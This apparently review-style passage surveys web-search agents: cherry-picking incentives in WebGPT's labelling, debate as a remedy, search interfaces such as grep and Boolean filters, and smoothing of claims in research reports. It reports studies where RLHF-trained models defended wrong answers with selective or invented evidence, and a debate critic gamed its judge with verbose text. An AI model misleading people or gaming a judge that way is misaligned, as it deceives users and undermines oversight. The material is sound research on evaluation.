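The labelling procedure creates an incentive to cherry-pick evidence. Suppose three studies found that a supplement prevents colds and seven found no effect. One answer says that the supplement works and quotes only the three favourable studies. Another quotes studies on both sides and says that it probably doesn't work. Every claim in the first answer is backed by a quote, and the labeller, who sees only the quotes that the model stored, has no sign that the seven studies exist. The first answer may well look better supported.

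Rejection sampling could make this worse, because each of the 64 attempts can collect different evidence and the reward model picks the one it predicts labellers will prefer. That attempt may be the best researched, but it may also be the most one-sided.

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI expected that a capable enough model would cherry-pick sources that people find convincing. They saw signs that WebGPT already did so, citing its acceptance of the assumptions in questions. This is weak evidence, given the mixed results of their own experiment. A model could also accept an assumption without cherry-picking, by copying the question's wording into its search and finding pages that share the assumption.

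Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the incentive more directly, though without web search. They trained a small model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the combination of a reward model and reinforcement learning described above, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People had three minutes to judge each answer. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but people approved its answers more often. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

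These results are in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but it remains uncertain how strongly ordinary training makes models act on that incentive.

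An agent can also gather one-sided evidence when nothing rewards it for doing so. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed set of medical studies for each of 200 questions and scored each study from −1 to 1 by which side it supported. They then changed only the order of the search results. Putting one side's studies first instead of the other's changed the average score of the studies the agents read by 0.24, about an eighth of the scale. A report based on either selection could cite every source correctly. Xiao and colleagues also developed a statistical correction that reduced this difference by 39%. It requires a known set of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to open each one, so it cannot show whether a search of the open web was fair.

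### Debate as a remedy

Nakano and colleagues suggest countering cherry-picking with debate, a training method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Models would learn to find evidence for and against a claim, and the labeller would see both sides. In the supplement example, an opponent could win by quoting the seven studies that the first answer left out.

Menick and colleagues suggested the same remedy, debate, for GopherCite, and noted that it would also help with claims that no page states outright. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher" with quotes, a model would have to list every president's occupations. In a debate, the claim stands if the opponent can't find a counterexample. The researchers thought statistical claims would need a stronger method.

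Apparently no one has yet trained web-browsing agents in this way, but researchers have tested parts of the idea. In the closest test with people, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 participants to judge claims about COVID-19. When two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides with cited sources, the share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy argued for one randomly chosen side, the share went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

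In the sessions with one adviser, hearing a one-sided case misled many participants. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the judgments that were initially right stayed right. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards debate, because the lone adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary model would not have to do.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern when 507 people judged claims about little-known technologies. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When language models acted as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters because developers often use models to judge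 answers, since human judgments are expensive.

Unlike these experiments, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) trained the debaters, using questions about long texts. As training continued, the debating model used more evidence. A model trained to argue alone used less, and most of the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first. This is the most direct sign that an opponent changes how a model uses evidence, although the debaters worked from one text and did not have to search for it.

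The judge's access to the evidence also matters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot. Software marks their quotes as verified if they match the text, much as WebGPT's browser does. Debate helps judges in this situation, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing the judge evidence it could not otherwise see. WebGPT's labellers lacked such evidence because they saw only the passages that the model had quoted.

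In the largest training experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used mathematics problems with checkable answers. One copy of a Google model wrote solutions, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while rewards kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. The critic also learned to exploit the judge in early trials, winning almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. Such a limit could be a serious handicap on the web, where a critic may need to quote several sources to show that an answer is one-sided.

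Some fact-checking systems use debates over web evidence to reach a verdict, not to train an agent to search. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), agents retrieve new evidence in each round, and if they still disagree at the end, a judge decides. *Debating Truth* (2025) tests debates over evidence retrieved beforehand with Google Search.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped on programming and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Three of their five pairs of models met both conditions, and debate made no difference in the other two. In a dispute over web sources, checking the critic's claims could mean opening the pages, which WebGPT's labellers did not have to do.

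## Search and navigation: queries, links, going back and command-line search

Since WebGPT, developers have dropped several of its commands and added others that ordinary browsers lack. These changes have affected what an agent can find and how much text it reads while searching.

OpenAI did not release WebGPT's browser, recordings or models, so a team from Tsinghua University, Tencent and other institutions built WebCPM, a public counterpart in Chinese (Qin, Cai and colleagues, 2023). Its interface has ten commands and, like WebGPT's, uses Bing. "Search" shows three results at a time, "Load Page" opens one of them, and "Go Back" returns to the results. The model sees at most 500 Chinese characters of a page at once. If a useful passage runs across two windows, the model can quote each part and join the last two quotes with "Merge". Unlike WebGPT, the model cannot follow links inside a page,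 so it can reach only pages that Bing returns.

Twenty-three people used this interface to answer 5,500 questions. They took an average of 22.9 actions per question, including 2.5 queries and 3.3 pages opened. In a search about crop circles, for example, one person opened the first result, went back, opened the third, and scrolled down four times and up three times before starting to quote.

The team discarded 26.2% of the questions it had written because the people searching could not find enough useful information. Inspectors then removed a quarter of the recordings for faults such as irrelevant or incorrect evidence. Both steps made the training examples cleaner, but left none in which a search rightly ended without an answer.

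Qin and colleagues trained separate modules, whereas WebGPT used one model for everything. One module chooses the next command, a second writes the query if the command is "Search", and a third selects the passage if the command is "Quote". Another model writes the answer. This division let the researchers test each skill separately, but the query-writing module is not trained on which queries led to good answers. The system's models had at most 10 billion parameters, and judges rated its answers at least as good as a person's in 32.5% of cases.

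### Search, open and find

Most current agents have three basic commands for searching, opening a page and finding text within it. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool lists these three actions and no command for scrolling, quoting or going back. The Microsoft system for company documents has the same three. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has one tool for searching the web and another for fetching a page. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched off both tools for their experiments on stored documents in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*.

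A developer who builds on such a tool also affects what the agent can reach. With OpenAI's tool, a developer can restrict searches to up to 100 websites or block up to 100, and can limit the agent to stored copies of pages. Readers of the answer would not know about these settings unless the developer disclosed them. The tool can also return a list of every page the agent consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages it cites. A checker can use the longer list to look for evidence the answer omitted.

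Researchers have tried several alternatives to ranked search results, and each reaches different material.

| Way of searching | What the agent can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked search | Pages that the search engine puts near the top | A useful page may rank too low to appear |
| Links | Pages that an opened page points to | The agent needs a good starting page |
| Boolean filters | Every document that meets a stated condition | Documents that use other words drop out |
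| Shell commands | Any line of text in a stored collection | The agent needs the files, and large collections produce many useless matches |

### When going back still matters

WebGPT needed a "Back" command because the search results disappeared from its context when it opened a page. If the full history stays in the context, the agent can read the first result and then open the fourth directly, and a back command would only return text it already has.

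On long runs, though, the history may outgrow the context. In one setting that Li and colleagues tested, once the observations exceed 240,000 characters, the software replaces all but those from the latest 12 turns with short placeholders. The agent can reopen a lost page if it still has the address. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), an agent that searches stored documents clears old results but keeps a list of the searches that produced them.

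Going back is harder on websites where the address does not record what the user has done. For example, an agent that has picked dates on an airline's website and opened a flight may get an empty form if it reloads an earlier address. The agent in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) returns to the nearest page whose address reliably reproduces it, then repeats the later clicks. It first tries this in a second browser tab, compares each page with a stored copy, and gives up if they differ.

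Some actions, such as deleting an item, cannot be undone. After each action, WebOperator checks what kind of request the browser sent. A GET request normally just fetches data, while a POST or DELETE request usually changes something on the server. After such a change, WebOperator discards the earlier states and starts a new search from the current page. With GPT-4o as its model, it completed 54.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent that only reads and cites public pages would seldom need these checks and restarts.

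### Following links

Links can lead an agent to a document whose wording it could not have guessed. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer-science papers, using the citations between papers as links. The agent starts with one paper, and the answer lies in one or two others, at most two citations away. The agent can search titles and abstracts by keyword, list a paper's references, list its section headings and read up to six whole sections in total.

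The researchers ran three models with no tools, with everything except keyword search, and with the full set.

| Model | No tools | Without keyword search | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.7% | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 48.6% | 79.3% | 82.5% |

Removing keyword search lowered performance by 3.1 to 10.0 points, whereas the other tools together added 23 to 35 points. Park and colleagues conclude that keyword search is dispensable and that following references and reading account for most of the gain.

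That conclusion depends heavily on the starting paper. An agent on the open web usually has to search before it has any page to start from, and it has far more to search than the 311 papers that lie within two citations of the starting paper in the average AgentHop question. The experiment also did not test keyword search without the reference lists. If that search could have found the same papers, links would have looked dispensable too. Because the researchers added link-following and reading together, the gain of 23 to 35 points includes the benefit of being able to read the papers.

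### Searching files with grep

Programmers have long searched files with grep, a program that prints every line containing a given piece of text. They run it from a shell, which can pass the output of one command to the next. An agent looking for reports of a flood in a town could print every line that names the town, keep those that also contain "flood", and display the first 20.

Li and colleagues call this approach direct corpus interaction. The agent searches the raw files with shell commands instead of a search engine. They compared it with ranked search on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. The ranked search used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, replacing ranked search with shell commands raised accuracy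 from 69.0% to 80.0% and reduced the cost of the full test from $1,440 to $1,016.

Some of that difference may come from the programs that ran the agents rather than from the commands. The shell agent ran inside Claude Code, which also supplies detailed prompts and handles long histories, while the ranked-search agent used the benchmark's own program. Li and colleagues also tested a much simpler shell agent with a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 100 of the questions.

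| Interface | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked search with embeddings | 45% | 18 | 5.0 cents |
| grep and reading files | 61% | 19 | 3.6 cents |
| Full shell | 73% | 35 | 10.2 cents |

With just grep and a command for reading files, the agent gained 16 points at a lower cost. The full shell added another 12 points but cost nearly three times as much.

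The shell agent's advantage came more from how it used the documents it found than from finding more of them. In the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it alone answered 176 questions correctly, and the ranked-search agent alone answered 76. For 142 of the 176, the ranked-search agent had retrieved at least one document containing needed evidence, and for 59 it had retrieved all such documents. The shell agent could look up a name inside a document, read the lines around it, and immediately search the whole collection for that name.

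An agent can use grep only on files it has access to, so it cannot replace a search engine for the open web. It suits company archives, downloaded pages and other stored collections, but works less well as they grow. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding irrelevant pages, the Claude agent's average tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, its accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 runs reached the limit on tool use.

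Grep prints matches in no useful order, and the software cuts off long outputs, so a search for a common word may show only matches from irrelevant files. The agent in *A New Role for Relevance* partly avoids this by first ranking the documents with embeddings and then making the search program scan them in that order. Its fullest version also ranks the matching extracts before the model sees them. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with GPT-5.4 mini, this version scored 84% with 23.9 tool calls per question, while a plain shell agent scored 78% with 99.1. After the researchers expanded the collection to a million documents, it still scored 79%.

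### What training with grep teaches

All these shell agents used models that could already write commands. *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to search this way. Reinforcement learning alone did not work because the model wrote commands so broad that they returned huge amounts of text, which crashed training even on machines with 1,024 gigabytes of memory.

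The researchers therefore started with imitation, but they generated the example searches with a larger model instead of recording people. For the earlier question about who was mayor of the town where a certain inventor died, one copy of the larger model, the Tutor, has the mayor's name and works backwards. It writes a command that finds a document naming the mayor, but the command must not include that name. If the command searches for the town, the town becomes the next target, and the Tutor looks for a document about the inventor's death without searching for the town's name.

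The software then reverses these steps to match the order of a real search. A second copy, which is not given the answer, writes the reasoning for each step, and the Tutor edits it to fit the command. A final check removes examples in which the reasoning mentions information that was not yet available to the agent. The small model learned from 10,000 such examples.

Reinforcement learning came next, using GRPO with five attempts per question. The reward was the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, or zero if the model broke the required format. Averaged over eight question sets, imitation alone scored 0.380 and both stages together 0.523. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage reached 0.324 before training collapsed.

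Imitation taught the model its basic technique of searching for exact text, filtering the results again and limiting the output. This technique hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but the model went from 3.06 commands per question to 2.56, displayed about ten lines per search instead of five, and wrote about 50% more reasoning. For comparison, Salemi and colleagues trained the same model with ranked search. Those agents at first learned to send more queries, whereas GrepSeek learned to send fewer but more elaborate commands. Some habits of a trained agent may therefore come from its interface and would not carry over to another one.

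GrepSeek averaged 0.523, against 0.495 for the best agent trained on ranked search. Its lead was larger on questions that require several steps, such as HotpotQA's, where it scored 0.623 against 0.566. It did worse on PopQA, partly because a search for a name without its accents misses pages that spell it with accents. It also sometimes used a less authoritative passage because that passage came first in the file. An agent that had to cite its evidence could cite the weaker source for the same reason.

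GrepSeek took about 8 seconds per question, compared with 5 to 6 for the agents with embeddings, mostly because it wrote more reasoning. It needed 14 to 17 gigabytes of memory, while the embedding indexes needed 70 to 221. In the faster version, the software first uses a lookup table to find which documents contain the requested words, then runs the search command only on those. This cut the average search of 21 million Wikipedia passages from 5.39 seconds to 0.07. The lookup table is a kind of index, although the agent never uses it directly.

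### Boolean filters, counts and saved results

A Boolean query joins conditions with AND, OR and NOT. Librarians and medical researchers have used such queries for decades. Writing them takes skill, but language models can now do it. In an example from *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches for government heatwave plans that recommend closing schools. Its query can require "heatwave plan" in the title, "school closure" in a section and a date after 2020, and exclude titles containing "workplace safety".

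Sieve filters documents with Boolean conditions, then ranks those that pass. The agent sees each document's title, section headings and a 25-word extract, and opens only the section it selects. To measure the filter's effect, the researchers compared Sieve with a version that had the same ranking methods and section-by-section reading but no Boolean filter. The filter improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three ranking methods and three question sets. With the default ranking, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 45.3% on HotpotQA and from 34.9% to 37.2% on a version of BrowseComp-Plus.

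The agents often wrote conditions that were too strict. Between 37% and 54% of Sieve's searches matched no document, so the software looked for partial matches instead. When Wang and colleagues removed this fallback, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell by 6.4 points. Strict conditions can also skew the evidence. If an agent requires the phrase "prevents colds", it will miss a study reporting that a supplement "had no effect on infections", and nothing in the results will show that the study exists.

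An agent can detect a bad search condition by counting the matches before it reads anything. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, built an interface called IndexAct, where a filter returns only the number of matching documents and a label for the saved set. Suppose an agent filters for "bridge collapse" and gets 4,200 documents, which the software saves as set A. Adding "Norway" leaves 35, saved as set B. Adding "1987" leaves none, so the agent returns to set B and reads the passages around "Norway" to check the date. It can also combine saved sets, for example by keeping only the documents that appear in both. The agent can still go back in this interface, but to a set of documents instead of a page.

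With GPT-5.4 nano, IndexAct answered 73.5% of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a plain shell agent. IndexAct's context held about 14,000 tokens on average, and the shell agent's held about 30,000. On 100 questions, IndexAct's accuracy stayed between 70% and 74% as the collection grew from 100,000 to 800,000 documents. On four sets of simpler questions about Wikipedia, it beat the best rival by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, margins that could be due to chance.

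Kim and colleagues also removed features one at a time from a version that scored 74%. The score fell to 66% when the agent could not reuse earlier sets, and to 62% when the interface reported only whether there were any matches, not how many. Automatically adding short extracts to the results lowered the score from 74% to 70%. With the extracts, the agents made fewer calls and saw less of the evidence, perhaps because they answered too soon after finding an early clue.

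### Why the comparisons disagree

Four of these teams compared ranked search with shell commands on BrowseComp-Plus or a version of it. They used different models, and two teams used only 100 of the questions. The table gives the best ranked-search result in each comparison.

| Source | Model | Ranked search | Plain shell | Team's own hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 nano | 45% | 73% | – |
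| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.4 nano | 48% | 63% | 74% |
| *A New Role for Relevance* | GPT-5.4 mini | 68% | 78% | 84% |
| Wang and colleagues | Tongyi-DeepResearch 30B | 37% | 22% | 37% |

The shell is well ahead of ranked search in three rows and far behind in the last. The model may explain this difference, since Tongyi-DeepResearch learned to search and visit web pages and may be poor at writing shell commands. But the shell agent also differed from the original, because Wang and colleagues built their own version. Sieve's results similarly vary between tests. It beat the shell by 15 points in its creators' test and lost to it by 10 in Kim and colleagues' test.

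Each team found that its own interface performed best, which is a reason to distrust small leads. Sieve, for example, beat the best ranked search on BrowseComp-Plus by only 0.7 points, although it used about a fifth fewer tokens. The evidence is stronger for combining exact matching with a ranking or an index than for using plain grep or ranked search alone, especially in large collections.

### Correct answers with less to cite

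None of these comparisons of search interfaces measured citation recall or precision. The agents mostly gave short answers, such as a name or the letter of an option, which the researchers checked against a reference. A correct answer may not depend on the search. GPT-5.3 codex correctly answered 48.6% of AgentHop's questions without tools, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

The closest available measure is the share of evidence-containing documents that an agent found, and the shell did worse on it. In Li and colleagues' test with GPT-5.4 nano, the shell agent found 28% of these documents on average and the agent with embeddings found 57%, even though the shell agent answered far more questions correctly. Kim and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, 44% against 54%.

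This matters little if the user wants only a name. But a cited answer might need a source for each of three facts that led to the name, and an agent that found one document and filled in the rest from memory has no source to cite for the other two facts. Switching to shell commands could therefore raise accuracy and lower citation recall. It might also improve citation precision, because the shell agent was better at isolating a short passage within a document. IndexAct is more promising on recall, since its agent saw 61% of the evidence documents and had the highest accuracy.

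An agent that searches better may still misuse the pages it opens. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia questions, agents opened a page containing needed evidence but still answered incorrectly on between 48% and 60% of all questions. This is partly due to strict marking, which required the exact wording of the reference answer. The share was similar for Sieve and for an ordinary agent that opened whole pages, so the new search commands did little to reduce these errors.

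## Reading whole pages or answering from search snippets

An agent can save a lot of reading by citing a page from its search snippet without opening it. According to Anthropic's documentation for the *Web fetch tool*, which Claude uses to open pages, an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens and the PDF of a research paper about 125,000. An agent that opened ten such papers for one report would read more than a million tokens.

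Snippets help agents decide what to open. When Wang and colleagues removed snippets from the results of Sieve, their search tool for stored documents, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points, even though the agent made more calls. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fetch-then-Explore* that a snippet can suggest a page is relevant but rarely contains enough to answer a question with several steps. An agent that relies on the snippet as evidence may never read the rest of the page.

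### What a snippet leaves out

Suppose an agent searches for whether a supplement prevents colds, and the snippet for one result reads, "Adults who took the supplement had 30% fewer colds than those who took a placebo." The agent writes that the supplement reduces colds by 30% and cites the page. Further down, the page explains that all the adults were marathon runners and that two earlier trials in the general public found no effect. The snippet supports the agent's sentence, and a reader who opens the page will find the 30% figure and may not read further.

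Search tools often show snippets that resemble the query, which favours sentences that state a result over those that state its limits. Other tools show the beginning of the document, but authors often leave the limits of their work until the end.

The reader may see even less of a source than the agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude's citations of search results include at most 150 characters of the source. In the documentation's example, Claude answers that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The extract gives the date but breaks off in a list of Shannon's professions without naming the town, so the reader has to open the Wikipedia article to check the birthplace.

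### Claim smoothing and how to score it

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied reports that sound more certain than their sources. They call a claim smoothed if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
3. The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

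Evidence here means the full text of every document the report cites, whether or not the agent opened it. Because of the second condition, a check that looks for one supporting passage can approve a smoothed claim.

The scoring method SmoothScore first uses a language model to extract a report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, along with any hedges. The model then goes through each cited document twice, once for passages that support a conclusion and once for passages that contradict or limit it. It groups the passages by topic to make findings on the same point comparable. Finally, a stronger model, GPT-5, judges how much the conclusion would have to change to reflect the evidence fairly.

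| Score | Repair | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | It can stay as written |
| 2 | Append | A caveat, with the conclusion unchanged |
| 3 | Revise | A change to its scope, certainty or comparison, though its direction holds |
| 4 | Recast | A much narrower or openly mixed conclusion |
| 5 | Replace | A different conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim materially smoothed at 3 or higher and severely smoothed at 4 or higher.

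The verdict depends on the claim's wording. One failure refutes "X always works" but doesn't count against "X can work". GPT-5 is also instructed not to decide by counting passages. One report predicted that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The method collected 61 passages for this claim and 77 in the search for evidence against it, but the score was only 2. The prediction held, except that it needed a caveat about tasks whose answers are hard to check.

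Some smoothed claims combine separate findings into a conclusion nobody tested. One report listed three ways to make a model more efficient and concluded that using them together would keep huge models fast, although its sources had only studied them separately. Other claims drop an experiment's conditions or use wording that is too absolute. Gemini Deep Research wrote that for cars combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser mapping, a fake satellite signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". GPT-5 gave this claim a 4. The claim's sources reported that the combination often detects fake signals but sometimes fails or reacts late.

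Smoothing seemed stronger when the question asked which of two approaches was more promising. An agent that has to choose one may leave out the reasons for doubt.

### Results for seven systems

The researchers tested four general models with web search, Google's Gemini Deep Research, and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The 125 questions came from four collections. The table shows the largest, ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research.

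| System | Mean score | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | Not visible |

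In all four collections, Luna and Sol had the lowest mean scores and Gemini had the highest. Gemini also wrote the longest reports and used the most documents, about 39 per report on ResearcherBench, compared with nine or ten for Luna and Sol. With more documents, the method has more places to find contrary evidence, which could inflate Gemini's score. But within a single system, reports with more documents scored about the same as reports with fewer, so the number of documents is probably not the main reason for Gemini's higher score.

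### How well people agreed with the scores

Two of the study's authors scored 73 claims by hand without knowing which system had written each one. They gave identical scores to 58% of the claims and scores within one point of each other to 96%. GPT-5's scores were identical to the first annotator's on 56% of the claims and within one point on 93%. Agreement within one point is less impressive than it looks, because most scores lie between 1 and 3.

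The first annotator agreed with GPT-5 on 62% of the claims it labeled materially smoothed, so the percentages in the table may be too high. GPT-5's scores may also exaggerate the differences between systems. In this sample, its mean score was 1.71 for Luna's claims and 3.04 for Gemini's. The annotator's means were 1.96 and 2.71, a gap just over half as large.

The order of the systems is more reliable than their scores. Singha Roy and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. Both gave higher scores than GPT-5 but, like GPT-5, put Luna first, DR Tulu second and Gemini Deep Research last. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to have ranked Luna first just because OpenAI made both. The sample used for this check contained no claims from the other four systems, so the check can't confirm their places.

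### How often agents open the pages they cite

On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited, or 19%, and 45 of its 65 reports cited only pages it had not opened. For the unopened pages, it relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 pages it cited, or 2%, and opened none for 44 of its reports.

These two rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI's tool lets researchers read the text that a search returns, but Anthropic's tool returns it encrypted, and Anthropic decrypts it for Claude but not for researchers. The text could be a sentence or most of a page. The basic version of the tool puts all of it into Claude's context, while in newer versions Claude can first write code to filter it. Sonnet 5's 2% therefore counts only complete pages that it fetched separately, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell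 how much it read.

OpenAI lets developers choose whether a search gives the model a low, medium or high amount of text, but doesn't promise an exact length. Developers can also remove the standard limit on how much text a long run of searches returns. The same model could therefore see much more or much less of a page that it cites without opening.

Opening most of the cited pages does not guarantee careful claims either. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited, but 55% of its claims were materially smoothed. When QUEST opens a page, another model reads it and returns passages and a short summary chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal. If that goal is to find support for a conclusion, passages that contradict the conclusion may never reach QUEST.

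### Giving agents the full documents

The systems differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether reading more reduces smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. In some versions, the models received the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with web search turned off. In some versions, they received calibration instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and admit when the evidence did not support one.

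| What the model received | Luna: materially smoothed | Sonnet 5: materially smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Either change alone helped modestly, except that the instructions helped Sonnet 5 more. Together they removed more than half of the materially smoothed claims, which was more than the sum of their separate reductions. This makes sense if the changes solve different parts of the problem. A model can't report that a trial involved only marathon runners if the snippet doesn't mention it, and a model that has read this detail may still leave it out unless asked for such details.

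The models achieved this even though, with both changes, their reports were 30–40% longer than the originals. The reports did contain about a tenth fewer main conclusions. However, the instructions largely match the criteria GPT-5 uses to score claims, so they may improve the score more than a reader's understanding. The models in the experiment also did not have to find the documents or decide which to open, and an agent that has to do both might gain less.

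One question asked how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. The original report advised that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". It scored 4, because the cited documents also reported success with freezing parts of the model. The version written with the documents and instructions listed freezing parts of the model among several workable methods and scored 1. Singha Roy and colleagues say that the main conclusion stayed the same but the practical advice changed, because the first version ruled out a method that the second included.

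Another of their tests suggests that a model may need the right passages more than whole documents. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports without searching again, and GPT-5 marked the revised reports against criteria that experts wrote for ResearcherBench.

| Material for the revision | Luna's gain | Sonnet 5's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| All cited documents | 4.1 points | 9.7 points |
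| Passages for and against each claim | 4.4 points | 12.0 points |

The selected passages worked at least as well as the full documents, with only a tenth to a fifth as much text. Unlike ordinary snippets, they came from a deliberate search for contrary evidence. Some of the gain may come from length, because revisions with new material were at least twice as long as the originals and so had more room to meet the criteria.

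Models also overstate claims in texts they receive directly. Singha Roy and colleagues cite work by Peters and Chin-Yee, who tested ten models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts did, and their summaries were nearly five times more likely to overgeneralise than summaries written by people.

### Whether opening pages makes answers more accurate

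A command for opening whole pages usually helps an agent on questions with short, checkable answers, but only if the agent uses it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) created an 830-question test that several teams later used to compare search commands. The paper's search tool returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. These snippets were generous, since for 86.5% of the questions at least one document with the answer gave it in its first 512 tokens. The researchers then gave two models a second command that returned a whole document.

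| Model | Accuracy with openings only | Accuracy with whole documents available | Documents opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.42% | 43.61% | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.36% | 11.69% | 0.27 |

Newer agents have since done far better on the same questions, but the reason for the difference between these two models is still instructive. Qwen3-32B could read the documents well enough. When Chen and colleagues put all the documents with relevant evidence into its prompt, it answered 83.25% of the questions correctly, not far behind GPT-4.1 at 93.49%. But when it had to search for itself, it ran about one search per question and opened about one document for every four questions.

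Opening pages can even reduce how much a model reads in total. *OpenResearcher* (2026) reports a test of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the same benchmark. With search alone, the model answered 43.86% of questions correctly. Adding a command for opening documents raised this to 56.39%, and adding one for finding text within them raised it to 62.17%. With all three commands, the model made 50 tool calls per question instead of 71 and used about a third fewer tokens. When it could not open a promising page, it apparently kept searching for a snippet that would answer the question.

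The same model was right 61.84% of the time when a document containing the answer appeared in its search results, and 86.72% of the time when it opened one. This comparison is weaker evidence for the value of opening pages than the experiment is, because a model is more likely to recognise and open the right document when its search is already going well. Some of the correct answers would probably have been right even if the model hadn't opened the document.

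Agents can also read selected parts of a page. The program in *CORE* (2026) retrieves whole passages, shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each, and lets it expand the text around any snippet. It was more accurate than two other research systems on three sets of questions and with three models. Its searches also returned much less text than those of Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the two systems. The comparison involved complete systems, so the snippets may not account for all of the improvement.

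In Liu and colleagues' *Fetch-then-Explore*, opening a page saves its full text to a file and shows the agent only a short record. The agent can later search all its saved pages at once and read up to 200 lines at a time. It can therefore save a page that looks promising while reading very little, and decide what to look for after it has learned more. Liu and colleagues compared this method with snippets alone, tools that return an extract or summary of an opened page, and ordinary commands for opening and searching one page at a time. Saving pages gave the highest accuracy on 200 BrowseComp questions with each of three models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to agents returning to pages they had left and finding evidence they had missed.

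### Showing a small model more of each source

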